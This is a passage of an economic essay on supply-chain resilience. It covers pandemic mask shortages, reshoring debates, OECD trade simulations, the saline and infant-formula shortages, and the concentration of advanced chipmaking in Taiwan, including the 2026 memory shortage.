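Such companies can ration parts instead. A carmaker with too few chips can put them into its most profitable models, or into cars that are otherwise complete. But rationing can make a shortage worse, because customers who expect to receive half of what they order may order twice as much, and suppliers then can't tell which customers are really short of parts.

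The model also treats failures as independent. Disasters like those of 2011 break many links at once, so in such cases the model overstates how much protection a second supplier gives, unless the two suppliers are far apart.

On the other hand, the model leaves out repairs. Its firms can't send people to a damaged factory, adapt another plant or recover machines from a flooded building, although all of this happened in 2011. Industrial production in the worst-hit prefectures fell by more than 40% at first but was only about 3.5% below its old level by the following February. Japan's main roads, railways and ports were largely working again by the end of March. The more than 2,000 people who went to Naka could reach the factory and had tools and spare parts because most of the country was undamaged. If the disaster had struck every industrial region at once, most of those people would have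 been needed at home.

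## The pandemic and the case for making things at home

The coronavirus pandemic reached almost every country within a few months, and they all needed the same medical goods at once. Countries were therefore much less able to help one another than the undamaged parts of Japan were to help the rest after the 2011 earthquake. In the spring of 2020, nurses in some of the world's richest cities wore the same mask for days. Many people concluded that their countries should go back to making medical goods themselves.

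### The argument from masks

Before the pandemic, China made roughly half of the world's surgical masks, about 20 million a day. When the virus spread there in January 2020, the government kept these masks for its own people, and importers bought about two billion more abroad in five weeks. France then requisitioned masks in early March, and Germany restricted mask exports. By late April the World Trade Organization had counted 80 countries and territories with new export restrictions, mostly on medical goods.

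The French state held about a billion surgical masks around 2010 but only about 117 million at the start of 2020. A factory at Plaintel in Brittany, which could make about 200 million masks a year, closed in 2018, and its machines were scrapped.

Supporters of reshoring can make a strong case from these events. A contract with a foreign factory is least reliable in a worldwide emergency, when the buyer needs it most, because the factory's own government may take the goods. Smith saw the same danger in the grain trade. A government can order a factory on its own soil to run night shifts, and can decide which hospitals get the masks. A working factory also keeps machines and trained people together, so it can expand in a crisis, which Plaintel could not do. Hospitals won't pay for this protection on their own, since most of the benefit goes to the rest of the country. On this view, the state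 should therefore pay for it, much as it pays for an army in peacetime.

The ministers who argued in 2020 for making more things at home usually wanted other measures too, such as a wider range of suppliers. Baldwin and Freeman quote France's economy minister, who asked for stockpiles, more varied suppliers and, "where appropriate", more European production. His Japanese counterpart said Japan had "become dependent on China" and called for both broader sources and more production at home.

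The mask shortage is weaker evidence for making things at home than it seems. According to the OECD's *Global value chains*, the worldwide shortage of medical equipment came from an unprecedented jump in demand, not a failure of supply, and China relieved the shortage of masks by making more. Its factories were making over 100 million a day by the end of February. If a country makes all the masks it uses in an ordinary year and a pandemic multiplies its needs by ten, its factories can supply only a tenth of them. Those factories are still a useful base for expansion, but expanding takes months without spare machines and the fine plastic filter fabric. China expanded in weeks partly because it already had the fabric makers, the machine builders and even carmakers willing to convert a workshop. The concentration that worried other countries also helped increase the supply of masks faster, though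 they had to wait until China had enough for itself.

Other shortages in 2020 had even less to do with foreign factories. Food supply chains held up well, according to the OECD, and most bottlenecks were in domestic processing and shops.

### Would countries have done better alone?

Bonadio, Huo and colleagues (2020), whose work Baldwin and Freeman review, tried to measure how much of the pandemic's damage came through foreign suppliers. They built a model of 64 countries and treated lockdowns as a sudden loss of labour. An industry lost more labour if few of its staff could work from home and if its country imposed a strict lockdown. They then simulated the same lockdowns in a world where every country made all its own inputs.

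With trade, about a quarter of the average fall in output came from abroad. It would be easy to conclude that self-sufficient countries would have lost a quarter less. But in the imaginary world the average fall was about the same, around 30%, and if anything slightly larger. Firms without foreign inputs relied more on domestic ones, which the lockdowns had disrupted too. (World output actually fell by about 3% over the whole of 2020. The model's figure is for strict lockdowns while they last.)

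Self-sufficiency helps a country in a pandemic only if its own lockdown is milder than its suppliers'. Suppose a factory buys three quarters of its inputs at home and a quarter abroad, and its output falls by the weighted average of the two losses. If the home lockdown stops 30% of production and the foreign one 20%, the factory loses 27.5% of its output, compared with 30% if it had bought everything at home. If the two lockdowns are the other way round, it loses 22.5%, compared with 20% if it had bought everything at home. Nobody deciding where to build a factory in 2015 could have known which lockdown would be milder.

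Eppinger and colleagues, whose simulated world without trade in parts was so much poorer, also simulated a shock confined to one foreign supplier, a 30% cut in China's output, as Baldwin and Freeman describe. With trade in parts, the effect on other countries ranged from a small gain to Russia's loss of 1%. Without it, most countries felt the shock less, as supporters of reshoring would expect, but France, Germany and Japan felt it more.

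### The OECD's simulation

The best-known warning against reshoring comes from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries. Its *Supply Chain Resilience Review* (OECD, 2025) estimated that relocalisation could cut world trade by over 18% and world output by more than 5%, and would make output less stable in more than half of the economies in the model. Arriola and colleagues had published matching simulations in 2020 as *Efficiency and risks in global value chains in the context of COVID‑19*.

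Their model represents the world economy as a large set of equations for what firms and households in each country buy, and from where. Prices adjust until every market balances. The economists compared a connected world, where trade is much as it was in 2020, to a localised one. In the localised world, every country puts a 25% tariff on all imports, about the level in rich countries just after the Second World War, and gives its producers of goods subsidies worth 1% of national output. Firms there also find it harder to switch between suppliers.

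Output was lower everywhere in the localised world. The OECD reports losses of 1.1% in India, 2.6% in China, 6.9% in the United States, 12.2% in Britain and 13.1% in Canada.

To test stability, the economists raised the cost of all trade between one country and the rest of the world by 10%, recorded how much each country's output changed, and repeated this for every country. Output changed by an average of 0.63% in the connected world and 1.03% in the localised one. Consumption changed by 1.77% and 2.70%, respectively. About half of the variation in output in the connected world came from shocks that began at home, which moving factories home would not prevent.

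Output became less stable in 16 of the 22 countries and regions. It became slightly more stable in France, South Korea, Mexico, Turkey, the United States and South-East Asia, but all six lost a large share of their output. South Korea gained the most stability, about three quarters of a percentage point, and lost 7.4% of its output. The others typically gained about a fifth of a point and lost more than 5%.

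### What the models assume

The finding about stability is weaker than the finding about cost because the economists assumed part of it. They made it harder to switch suppliers in the localised world, and that difficulty makes an economy respond badly to a shock. The OECD gives reasons for this assumption, such as that governments might require subsidised firms to buy at home. It is a defensible guess, but some of the extra instability comes from it rather than from the tariffs or subsidies.

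The simulated policy is also far more drastic than what most supporters of reshoring want, because every country taxes every import. Subsidising two mask factories and a penicillin plant would hardly affect world trade, and the 5% loss can't be used to estimate what that would cost. Manufacturers have not moved home on a large scale so far. The OECD finds that the domestic share of the value of manufacturing in its member countries has recently been steady at 62–65%.

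The shocks in the simulation are also mild. Trade costs rise by 10% for one country at a time, and by the same amount in every industry. The simulation doesn't include factory fires or export bans. Firms have time to adjust, whereas Boehm and colleagues found that American factories had almost no room to adjust in the first months after the Japanese earthquake. A model of this kind doesn't capture stocks running out, or a whole assembly line stopping for lack of one part, such as the microcontrollers that carmakers lacked in 2021.

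A more basic problem is that these models measure damage by the value of output, which can be a poor guide to how badly people need something. American sales of infant formula are a few billion dollars a year in an economy of more than $25 trillion. If all of it disappeared, the direct loss would be around 0.02% of output, less than the rounding error in most of these results.

Schwellnus, Haramboure and Samek used data on disruptions abroad during the pandemic to estimate how much they reduced domestic production. The losses were largest where a few countries and a few firms dominated supply. This supports concern about concentration, but it gives no reason to prefer a concentrated supplier at home.

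Overall, the simulations make a convincing case against relocalising whole economies. They can't settle whether a country should make its own masks.

### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure the concentration of trade using customs records, which sort goods into about 5,000 product codes. One simple measure is the share of world exports that comes from the five largest exporting countries. By this measure, the OECD finds that computers and phones are the most concentrated group of products. The five largest exporters account for an average of 79% of computer exports and 75% of phone exports. For some telephone parts, China, Vietnam and South Korea provide three quarters of the world's supply.

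The five-country share is 100% whether a market has five equal suppliers or one large supplier and four small ones. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index differs between these cases because it squares each supplier's share before adding them up. Five suppliers with 20% each give 5 × 0.2² = 0.20, while one with 80% and four with 5% each give 0.8² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.65. Dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal suppliers, which is five in the first market and about one and a half in the second.

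The OECD's *Resilient supply chains* classes about 30% of world exports as highly concentrated, so most trade still has several sources. But significant import concentration, where a country depends heavily on very few sources for a product, rose by about half between the late 1990s and the early 2020s. Countries outside the OECD drove most of the increase, and China's growth probably explains a large part of it. China's score on one OECD measure of how central a country is to world production has more than doubled since the mid-2000s in metals, medicines, textiles and machinery.

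All such figures depend on where the researchers draw the line between concentrated and diversified. They also measure concentration by country, not by factory, so a product from a single country might come from two hundred workshops or from one building. Import figures also leave out goods that a country makes for itself, even if very few factories make them.

### Saline from a single valley

Hospitals use saline, or sterile salt water, to treat dehydration and to carry drugs into a vein. Almost any country could make it, but the bags are heavy and cheap, and their contents must be sterile. Manufacturers therefore do best with a few very large plants close to their customers.

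In September 2017, Hurricane Maria cut the power to three Baxter plants in Puerto Rico. Baxter supplied close to half of the small saline bags that American hospitals used. The plants were back on grid power by Christmas, but hospitals stayed short of bags well into a bad flu season. Nurses injected drugs into veins by hand with syringes, and regulators let Baxter import bags from its factories in Ireland, Australia and elsewhere.

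Seven years later, Baxter also lost a plant on the mainland when Hurricane Helene flooded its factory at North Cove, North Carolina, at the end of September 2024. ABC News' *IV Fluid Shortage Likely to Extend Into Early 2025* reports that the factory provided about 60% of the intravenous fluids used in the United States. The American Hospital Association's *FDA announces end to IV saline solution shortage* gives the same figure for the whole company, so the factory's share may have been somewhat smaller.

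Baxter began rationing, and from 9 October customers could get 60% of their usual orders, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Baxter International releases first IV solutions manufactured at hurricane-hit NC facility*. If Baxter normally supplied 60% of the market, the country was short of roughly a quarter of its normal supply (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24), before counting any extra bags from other suppliers. Many hospitals postponed operations. About two weeks after Helene, another hurricane headed for a Florida plant belonging to B. Braun, a second large supplier. Trucks moved the plant's stock inland, and the plant escaped damage.

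Baxter's *U.S. IV Products* (2025) reports that nine of North Cove's ten production lines were running by 13 January 2025. The tenth returned on 28 January, restoring full production four months after the flood, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Baxter IV plant restores pre-hurricane production*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't declare the saline shortage over until 8 August, more than ten months after the flood, and some other fluids were still scarce then. Officials had filled part of the gap with imports from Europe and Asia, according to Bettelheim's *FDA says IV fluid shortage from hurricane is over* (2025).

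The hurricane wasn't the only cause. Health Care News' *FDA says IV saline shortage is over* (2025) reports that, according to the FDA, this type of saline had been in shortage since 2018. There was therefore hardly any buffer when the plant flooded.

### Infant formula

Infant formula is an even better test of reshoring, because by 2022 the United States already made about 98% of what it used. Tariffs of up to 17.5% and strict labeling and approval rules kept most foreign brands out. Four companies held nearly all of the market, and the largest, Abbott, had around 40%.

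In February 2022 Abbott closed its plant in Sturgis, Michigan, after inspectors found dangerous bacteria there and several babies who had drunk its formula fell ill. The plant made perhaps a fifth of the country's infant formula. By late May one retail survey found more than 70% of formula products out of stock, although other trackers gave much lower figures. The plant reopened in early June, flooded less than two weeks later, and started again in July. Shelves were still emptier than normal that autumn.

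Substitutes were hard to find. A mother who has stopped breastfeeding can't easily start again, and home-made formula can be dangerous. Some babies with allergies or metabolic disorders can digest only particular products, several of which came mainly from Sturgis. A federal programme for poor families paid for about half of all formula, but in each state its contract covered a single company's brand. Most families had only a week or two's supply at home.

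The government relaxed its import rules in May and flew in formula from Europe and Australia. A country that made almost all its own formula therefore relied partly on foreign factories to relieve the shortage. Its trade barriers had made the shortage worse by keeping those factories' products out.

A supporter of reshoring could fairly point out that both industries needed more plants. But extra plants protect a country wherever they stand, provided that one storm can't reach them all and that goods can cross the border. Domestic production did bring one of the promised advantages, since federal inspectors could enter the Sturgis plant and the government could order suppliers to serve formula makers first.

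### New factories, more suppliers or bigger stocks

Each remedy covers some shocks and leaves others untouched.

| Remedy | Main cost | Covers well | Covers badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshoring | Dearer goods every year | Foreign export bans, blocked sea routes | Disasters at home, sudden jumps in demand |
| Diversification | Smaller orders from each supplier, more suppliers to check | A fire, flood or closure at one plant | Anything that hits all suppliers at once |
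| Stockpiling | Buying, storing and replacing the stock | Any short disruption, whatever the cause | Disruptions that outlast the stock |

Whether a country should stockpile a product or make it at home depends heavily on the product. Suppose, with invented but realistic figures, that a country uses a million masks a day in normal times and ten million in a pandemic, and that suppliers need 120 days to catch up. The country would need a stock of 1.2 billion masks to cover those 120 days, which would cost $60 million at five cents each. Hospitals use 365 million masks a year, so by using the oldest first they would replace the whole stock in a little more than three years, before the masks expire. After the initial purchase, the country would pay mainly for warehouses. If it instead made its everyday masks at home for five cents more each, it would pay about $18 million extra every year and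 have only a tenth of the masks it needs in a pandemic.

Saline is much harder to store. North Cove made about 1.5 million bags a day. Replacing four months of its output would take 180 million bags, weighing up to 180,000 tonnes at a kilogram each, and the bags expire after a couple of years. A second large plant in another region, or standing permission to import, looks more sensible than a stockpile that large. Smaller reserves can still cover the first weeks of a shortage. Medical Device Network reports that in 2025 Baxter and Vizient, a company that buys supplies for hospitals, added intravenous fluids to Vizient's reserve programme.

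The OECD warns that stockpiles can worsen swings in demand, presumably because everyone refills them at once, and that governments may store the wrong goods. A stockpile of masks, for example, would not have helped parents looking for baby formula. Diversification requires less foresight. According to Baldwin and Freeman, Japanese carmakers spread their orders among more suppliers after the 2011 earthquake, which protects them against an earthquake or a fire without requiring them to predict which will happen. But diversification is hardly possible for the most advanced chips.

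Thakur-Weigold and Miroudot's *Promoting resilience and preparedness in supply chains* recommends separate strategies for everyday disruptions and major crises. This seems sensible because firms have good reasons to prepare for late ships and small fires, which cost them money most years, but much less reason to prepare for a pandemic. That job therefore falls largely to governments.

Reshoring makes most sense for goods that people can't do without for long, that are hard to store, and that a foreign government might withhold. Even then, a new factory needs customers after the emergency ends. Prestige Ameritech, a mask maker in Texas, expanded during the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and had to lay off workers when hospitals went back to cheaper imports. Many American firms that began making masks in 2020 closed or cut production the following year for the same reason.

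## Advanced chips made in Taiwan

A plant for the most advanced computer chips costs around $20 billion and takes several years to build, compared with a few months for a face mask factory. Only three companies run such plants, and one of them, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes about 90% of these chips. Several earthquakes have stopped TSMC's plants, but never for much more than a week, so nobody knows from experience what a long stoppage would do.

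TSMC is a *foundry*, a company that makes chips for firms that only design them, such as Apple, Nvidia and AMD. It held a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), which uses figures from the research firm TrendForce. Samsung of South Korea came second with 5.9% and SMIC of China third with 5.4%. The market scores about 0.53 on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which makes it slightly more concentrated than a market split equally between two suppliers.

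Calvó López and Golub write in *America's supply chains are a disaster waiting to happen* that in 2023 TSMC made more than 60% of the world's semiconductors and over 90% of the highly advanced ones. The 60% figure is TSMC's share of foundry work, which is making chips for other companies, and is often mistaken for its share of all chips. That share is much smaller, because many companies, including Intel, Samsung and Texas Instruments, make their own. The 90% figure is close to other estimates, such as the 85% in *A new look at the microchip's midlife crisis*, strategy+business' review of Chris Miller's book *Chip War*.

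### From quartz to a finished chip

The silicon in an AI data centre's processors comes from quartz, one of the most common minerals on Earth. Refiners purify the silicon until fewer than one atom in a billion is foreign, and Wacker of Germany and Hemlock of the United States make most of the silicon that is pure enough for chips. Wafer makers then melt it at over 1,400°C in a quartz crucible. The crucible must not contaminate the silicon, and very few quartz deposits are pure enough to make one. Two companies mine most of this quartz around Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina.

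Wafer makers pull a single large crystal out of molten silicon and saw it into discs 30 centimetres across. Five companies make about four fifths of these wafers, and two of them, Shin-Etsu and Sumco of Japan, make about half of all wafers of this size.

At a TSMC plant, machines print circuits onto the wafer with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. To produce it, a laser hits tiny drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning each into a plasma far hotter than the surface of the sun. The laser alone has almost half a million parts. Each EUV machine costs $100 million, according to strategy+business. The newest model costs more than three times as much. The Dutch company ASML makes all of these machines, according to Energy Skeptic's *Book review of "Chip War" and the Fragility of microchips*. ASML in turn depends on one German company, Zeiss, for the mirrors.

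A wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months before TSMC cuts it into separate chips. An AI processor then needs *packaging*, in which a plant joins it to stacks of fast memory and mounts everything on a base. Three companies make the memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron, an American company that also has plants in Taiwan and Japan. TSMC does most of the packaging, mainly in Taiwan.

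| Step | Main producers | Approximate share of world supply |
|---|---|---|
| Quartz for crucibles | Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, both at Spruce Pine | 70–90% of the purest grade |
| Wafers | Shin-Etsu, Sumco, GlobalWafers, Siltronic, SK Siltron | 80% together |
| EUV machines | ASML | 100% |
| Most advanced processors | TSMC | 85–90% |
| Fast memory for AI | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | nearly 100% together |
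| Packaging for AI processors | TSMC | well over half |

These are estimates from the last few years, and the one for quartz is especially rough because the mining companies publish little.

Making a chip requires every step in the series. Calvó López and Golub call a supply network diamond-shaped when a buyer's separate suppliers all depend on the same firm further up the chain. For example, Nvidia and AMD both send their designs to TSMC, so a data-centre owner who buys from both still depends on TSMC.

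### Why there are so few plants

The cost of building plants is one reason advanced chipmaking is concentrated. *TSMC considers Texas for new $22B plant as Arizona waits in wings* (Mencinger, 2026) puts the cost of a possible new plant at $22 billion. According to Focus Taiwan, TSMC's first three plants in Arizona were to cost $65 billion in total, or about $22 billion each.

Suppose a $20 billion plant can process 30,000 wafers a month and its owner wants to recover the cost in five years. The plant must then recover $4 billion a year from 360,000 wafers, or about $11,000 per wafer, before paying for staff, power or materials. If it runs at half capacity, that figure doubles to $22,000, more than the roughly $20,000 that such a wafer sells for. A second company would need enormous orders from its first years. In 2018, the American foundry GlobalFoundries gave up trying to make the most advanced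 chips because it could not expect enough orders.

The other reason is accumulated skill, without which a rival could buy the same machines from ASML and still lose most of its chips. Suppose a chip goes through 1,000 steps and each step leaves it undamaged 99.9% of the time. Only 37% of the chips will work at the end (0.999 to the thousandth power). At 99.99% per step, 90% will work. Engineers find these small improvements by running huge numbers of wafers and tracing what went wrong, so the company with the most customers learns fastest.

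TSMC's success also gives it the money to build more plants. In the third quarter of 2026, it had sales of $46.7 billion, enough to pay for two new plants, and kept 58.7% of that as operating profit. Its suppliers and engineers are also clustered nearby. Calvó López and Golub explain that firms gain from being close to specialised workers, suppliers and one another's know-how, so each firm that arrives makes a place more attractive to the next.

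The American writer Barry Lynn (2012) puts more of the blame on politics. In *Built to Break*, he argues that the United States weakened its antitrust rules in 1981 and opened trade in the 1990s without managing where production went, which left companies free to merge or to buy everything from one supplier. This may well explain the concentration of simple parts like dashboards and windscreen wipers, where several factories could make money, but it explains less about advanced chips. More than twenty companies made leading-edge chips in the early 2000s, and most dropped out as plants became more expensive. Strict antitrust enforcement might have kept a few of them going longer, but probably only with subsidies.

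### The 1999 earthquake and Lynn's warning

On 21 September 1999 a magnitude 7.6 earthquake killed about 2,500 people in Taiwan and cut the power to Hsinchu, where 28 chip plants stood in one science park. TSMC (1999) reported the same day that its buildings and its water and air systems had survived. According to Semiconductor Digest, TSMC had a quarter of its usual electricity on the third day and full power on the fifth. Wafer production was at 20% of normal on the fifth day and 90% on the eighth.

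Other reports are broadly consistent. On 27 September, TSMC expected to reach 80% of normal production on 30 September. UMC, another Taiwanese foundry, said in *Return to Production for 90% of Fab Equipment* (1999) that 90% of its machinery was running again but that September's sales would be about 25% lower. That is about a week's sales, which matches the length of the stoppage.

The stoppage was short because most of what the plants needed was still available. Equipment makers sent teams to check and repair their machines. TSMC's president had warned of a much longer disruption if the company couldn't run at full power, but the electricity company restored supply to the whole park, which repair crews could reconnect to a working grid.

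Customers' factories in California and Texas still began to close within days, and companies such as Dell and Hewlett-Packard sent workers home, according to Penguin's summary of Lynn's *End of the Line* (2006). Lynn calls this the first true "industrial crash" and says that the week's interruption snarled many electronics production systems for months. Part of the delay was probably unavoidable, since the chip plants had to start again on any half-finished wafers they had lost.

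An earlier sign came in July 1993, when an explosion at a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Japan destroyed half the world's capacity to make a resin for chip casings. Lynn said at the Wilson Center's *Book Launch -- End of the Line* (2005) that the price of memory chips doubled and computers cost $100 more. He also named a flu pandemic as a future danger to supply chains.

Lynn blames concentration more than just-in-time production, and compares two accidents to show why. In February 1997 a fire at a Toyota supplier, Aisin Seiki, destroyed the machines that made a brake valve. Toyota held almost no stock, so its main factories stopped within hours, and output fell about 70,000 vehicles short. Other Japanese carmakers carried on because they bought their valves elsewhere. In July 2007 an earthquake damaged the factories of Riken, which made piston rings that cost about three dollars each. Toyota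 and eleven other car and truck makers had to stop production because they all relied on Riken.

Two accidents can't prove much, but comparing them helps separate the effects of thin stocks from those of concentration, which people often confuse. Toyota stopped within hours both times because its stocks were thin, while eleven other companies stopped in the second accident because supply was concentrated. Larger stocks would have helped both times, so Lynn's comparison doesn't clear just-in-time production of blame. Lynn's Open Markets Institute doesn't recommend purely local supply. *The Open Markets Primer on Economic Interdependence, Industrial Supply Chains, and Shocks* warns that local systems can be just as fragile as international ones.

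In 2005 Lynn proposed that no more than a quarter of any key product should come from one country, and that companies should have to use at least two suppliers and disclose what they depend on. The journalist Paul Magnusson, commenting on Lynn's talk, predicted stiff opposition and compared the idea to "Buy American" rules, which had left the army short of body armour in Iraq when domestic suppliers couldn't keep up. The quarter limit would be impossible to meet for the most advanced chips today, because it requires at least four producing countries and only Taiwan, South Korea and the United States make them in quantity. Disclosure would be much cheaper, and the twelve carmakers would have learned about Riken from it.

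### Later earthquakes

Taiwan's plants were better prepared when a magnitude 7.4 earthquake struck in April 2024. Fortune (2024) reports that TSMC had anchored its equipment, fitted dampers that reduced the shaking of its buildings by 15–20%, and installed an early warning system. TSMC restored as much as 80% of its capacity within ten hours, according to PC Gamer's *Taiwanese chipmaking bounces back after last week's 7.4 magnitude earthquake*. A Micron memory plant reportedly had to scrap more than 60% of the wafers in production, but memory prices hardly changed. I-Connect007's *Minimal Initial Damage to DRAM and Foundry Production Lines Following Major Earthquake* attributes the stable prices to weak demand, which had left plenty of memory on the market.

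Luck also helped, because the epicentre was on the mountainous east coast and most of the plants are in the west. In 2024 the southern city of Tainan had 58% of Taiwan's advanced processor capacity, according to TechInsights' *Taiwan Earthquake Expected to Have a Short-Term Impact*. A similar earthquake directly beneath Tainan could do far more damage.

In SupplyChainBrain's *Taiwan Quake Was a Lesson in Resiliency for the Global Supply Chain*, the analyst Santoro argues that preparations such as dampers and anchors make it less urgent to spread production across countries. That is a fair conclusion about earthquakes, but these measures don't help against a blockade.

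### The car-chip shortage of 2021

The shortage of 2021 began when car sales collapsed in the spring of 2020 and carmakers cut their chip orders. The foundries sold the capacity to makers of laptops, games consoles and other products people wanted at home. Car sales recovered within months, but the carmakers now had to wait behind those customers. In February 2021 a winter storm stopped several chip plants in Texas, and in March a fire damaged Renesas's factory at Naka, which the 2011 earthquake had shut down.

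Carmakers lost $210 billion in sales that year, according to Calvó López and Golub, who also cite a Goldman Sachs analysis that found effects in 169 industries. Apple put its own loss at $6 billion in a single quarter. Calvó López and Golub compare the carmakers' loss to more than half of the industry's usual annual profits, but this makes it sound worse than it was because lost sales are not the same as lost profits. Several carmakers had very profitable years because scarce cars sold at high prices.

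Most of the missing chips were cheap ones that foundries make on older equipment. TSMC's newest plants couldn't simply take over, because engineers design each chip for a particular production process, and few companies wanted to build new plants for such low-priced products. Toyota coped better than its rivals at first. After 2011 it had asked its suppliers to hold several months' stock of chips, which helped it avoid large production cuts until September 2021, but the stocks ran out before supply recovered.

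### The flood at Spruce Pine

In late September 2024, Hurricane Helene, which also flooded Baxter's saline factory nearby, dropped about two feet of rain on Spruce Pine. The storm cut the power and washed out roads and railway lines. Both quartz companies stopped work, and newspapers around the world warned of a chip shortage.

No shortage followed. The plants had only minor damage, and both companies were producing again within weeks. Quartz also keeps indefinitely and takes up little space, and the crucible and wafer makers further along the chain held their own stocks. In the rough formula for losses, the failed share *s* was very large, perhaps four fifths of the purest grade, but users lost nothing because the buffer *B* was longer than the stoppage *T*.

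If the quartz mines had closed for two years, wafer makers would have had to rely on substitutes. Other deposits exist, and manufacturers can make very pure synthetic quartz at a much higher price. Wafer makers would probably have paid it, because a crucible costs little compared with the chips made from the silicon it holds. But expanding production would have taken time, and they would probably have lost some output in the meantime.

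### The memory shortage of 2026

The 2026 shortage is worse than any of these for people who buy phones and computers, although no factory failed. AI data centres need a lot of memory. The fast memory used next to AI processors takes up about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so when a manufacturer switches wafers to it, the supply of ordinary memory falls by much more than the supply of fast memory rises. According to the market researcher IDC, whose forecasts appear in Gangwar (2026), *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, supply agreements and locked-in AI orders accounted for about half of available memory capacity by December 2026.

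Smartphone shipments fell a record 22% in the third quarter of 2026, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). The table gives IDC's annual figures, some of the earlier ones calculated from its growth rates.

| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average phone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
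| Computers shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

The average price of a phone is set to rise by half in two years, partly because makers are dropping their cheapest models. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) points out that this raises the average even if no individual phone's price changes. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027, or from 42% of the market to 19%.

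By a rough calculation, the shift away from phones under $200 accounts for a little over half of the forecast increase in the average price. The calculation assumes that these phones sell for $150 on average, which means the others averaged about $677 in 2025. If both prices stayed the same and only the mix changed, the overall average would rise to about $577. The split between mix and price increases isn't exact, because some cheap phones leave the group when their makers raise the price above $200.

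Buyers of cheap phones lose most from the memory shortage. IDC expects shipments of Android phones to fall 15.8% in 2027, but iPhone shipments only 2.8%. Memory goes to whoever can pay most, as grain did in colonial India, and a company building a data centre can outbid someone with $150 to spend on a phone. Memory is hard to substitute because phones can't work without it, though makers can put in less. IDC doesn't expect relief until the second half of 2028, since new plants take years to build and their first output will probably go to AI and servers. Keeping old phones gives people a large buffer against the shortage.

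### A war or blockade

A conflict over Taiwan could stop its chip plants for far longer than any earthquake has. China claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. Even a blockade that damaged nothing would soon be serious, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. Gas produces close to half its electricity, and in 2025 the island stored only about eleven days' supply of gas.

In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics, the research arm of the news company, estimated what the first year would cost as a share of national output:

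| | World | Taiwan | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 10.2% | 40% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Blockade | 5% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 3.3% |

A war over Taiwan would cost the world an estimated $10 trillion, assuming the United States joins the fighting, Taiwan's chip exports stop, China and the West put up severe trade barriers against each other, and financial markets fall sharply. Much of the loss therefore comes from the break with China and would occur even if Taiwan made no chips.

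In December 2022, Rhodium Group, an American research firm, published a narrower estimate, which assumed that a blockade stops all trade with Taiwan and left out sanctions and any military response. It found well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, and estimated that companies that need Taiwanese chips could lose up to $1.6 trillion a year in revenue. These figures aren't directly comparable with Bloomberg's, because the revenues of the processor company, the computer maker and the shop all include the value of the same chip.

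Both estimates depend on guesses about how well users could substitute other chips, and the evidence from 2011 suggests that they could substitute very little in the first months. Both also cover too short a period to include much of the rebuilding. If the world lost 150 EUV machines in Taiwan, ASML would need more than three years to replace them at its 2024 rate of 44 sales a year, even if nobody else bought any. New plants would also need thousands of experienced engineers, many of whom live in Taiwan. Production could be rebuilt, because ASML and its suppliers are in Europe and America, and other companies know how to make advanced chips, but returning to the old level would probably take most of a decade.

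Some people think the size of these losses keeps the peace. The journalist Craig Addison called this the "silicon shield" in a 2001 book of that name. China's factories need Taiwanese chips, so an attack would hurt China too, and the United States has a strong reason to defend the island. The idea that trade prevents war is older than chips. Lynn points out that the European Coal and Steel Community of 1950 tied French and German industry together to prevent another war between the two countries. Magnusson makes a similar point about American policy after 1945.

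Bloomberg's figures partly support the argument, since China would lose more than twice as large a share of its output as the United States. But leaders don't always put output first. Germany and Britain went to war in 1914 even though they were among each other's best customers. Mutual dependence also deters war only while both sides depend on the supply, and American export controls have kept many of the most advanced AI chips from Chinese buyers since 2022. Peace in the Taiwan Strait has other plausible causes, above all the difficulty of invading an island that the United States might defend. The shield probably helps too, but nobody can tell how much.

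### What AI adds

Both estimates were made before most of the growth in AI services. Calvó López and Golub stress that TSMC is the main manufacturer for Nvidia, whose processors run most of these services. They also quote Pat Gelsinger, then the head of Intel, who said that every aspect of life is going online and that all of it runs on semiconductors. When a bank or hospital uses an AI model to do some of its work, that work also comes to depend on TSMC's plants.

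Lynn made a related argument in 2012 about the offices in India that processed cheques and data for American companies. After the attacks of September 2001, large firms had to keep copies of their records in more than one place, but the copies were little use if the only people who could process them were cut off. The same reasoning applies to AI. A hospital that keeps its records on site may still be unable to process them if it has dismissed the staff who did that work and can't get enough computing power.

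A halt in chip production would cause harm more slowly than a loss of electricity, because processors already in data centres would keep working. If owners normally replace a fifth of their processors each year, they would still have four fifths of their computing power after twelve months without deliveries, and more if they kept the old machines running. Prices would rise well before then, because demand for AI has been growing quickly and no new processors would arrive to meet it.

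### New plants in America, Japan and Europe

TSMC is building abroad faster than ever, mostly in Arizona, where it plans to invest $265 billion. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) describes its progress there as of December 2026. Chipmakers label each generation of technology with a size in nanometres (nm), with smaller sizes for newer generations. The first plant has made 4 nm chips in quantity since late 2024, including more than 100 million for Apple in 2026. Builders finished the shell of the second in 2025, but TSMC doesn't expect to make 3 nm chips there in volume until the second half of 2027. The third should start by the end of the decade. TSMC broke ground on the fifth on 4 December and gave no date for production.

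TSMC's first plant in Arizona seems to be a success. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the plant is contributing to profits and that the share of its chips that work is comparable to that in Taiwan. This suggests that TSMC's skills can be moved, although the company needed experienced staff from Taiwan to get the plant started.

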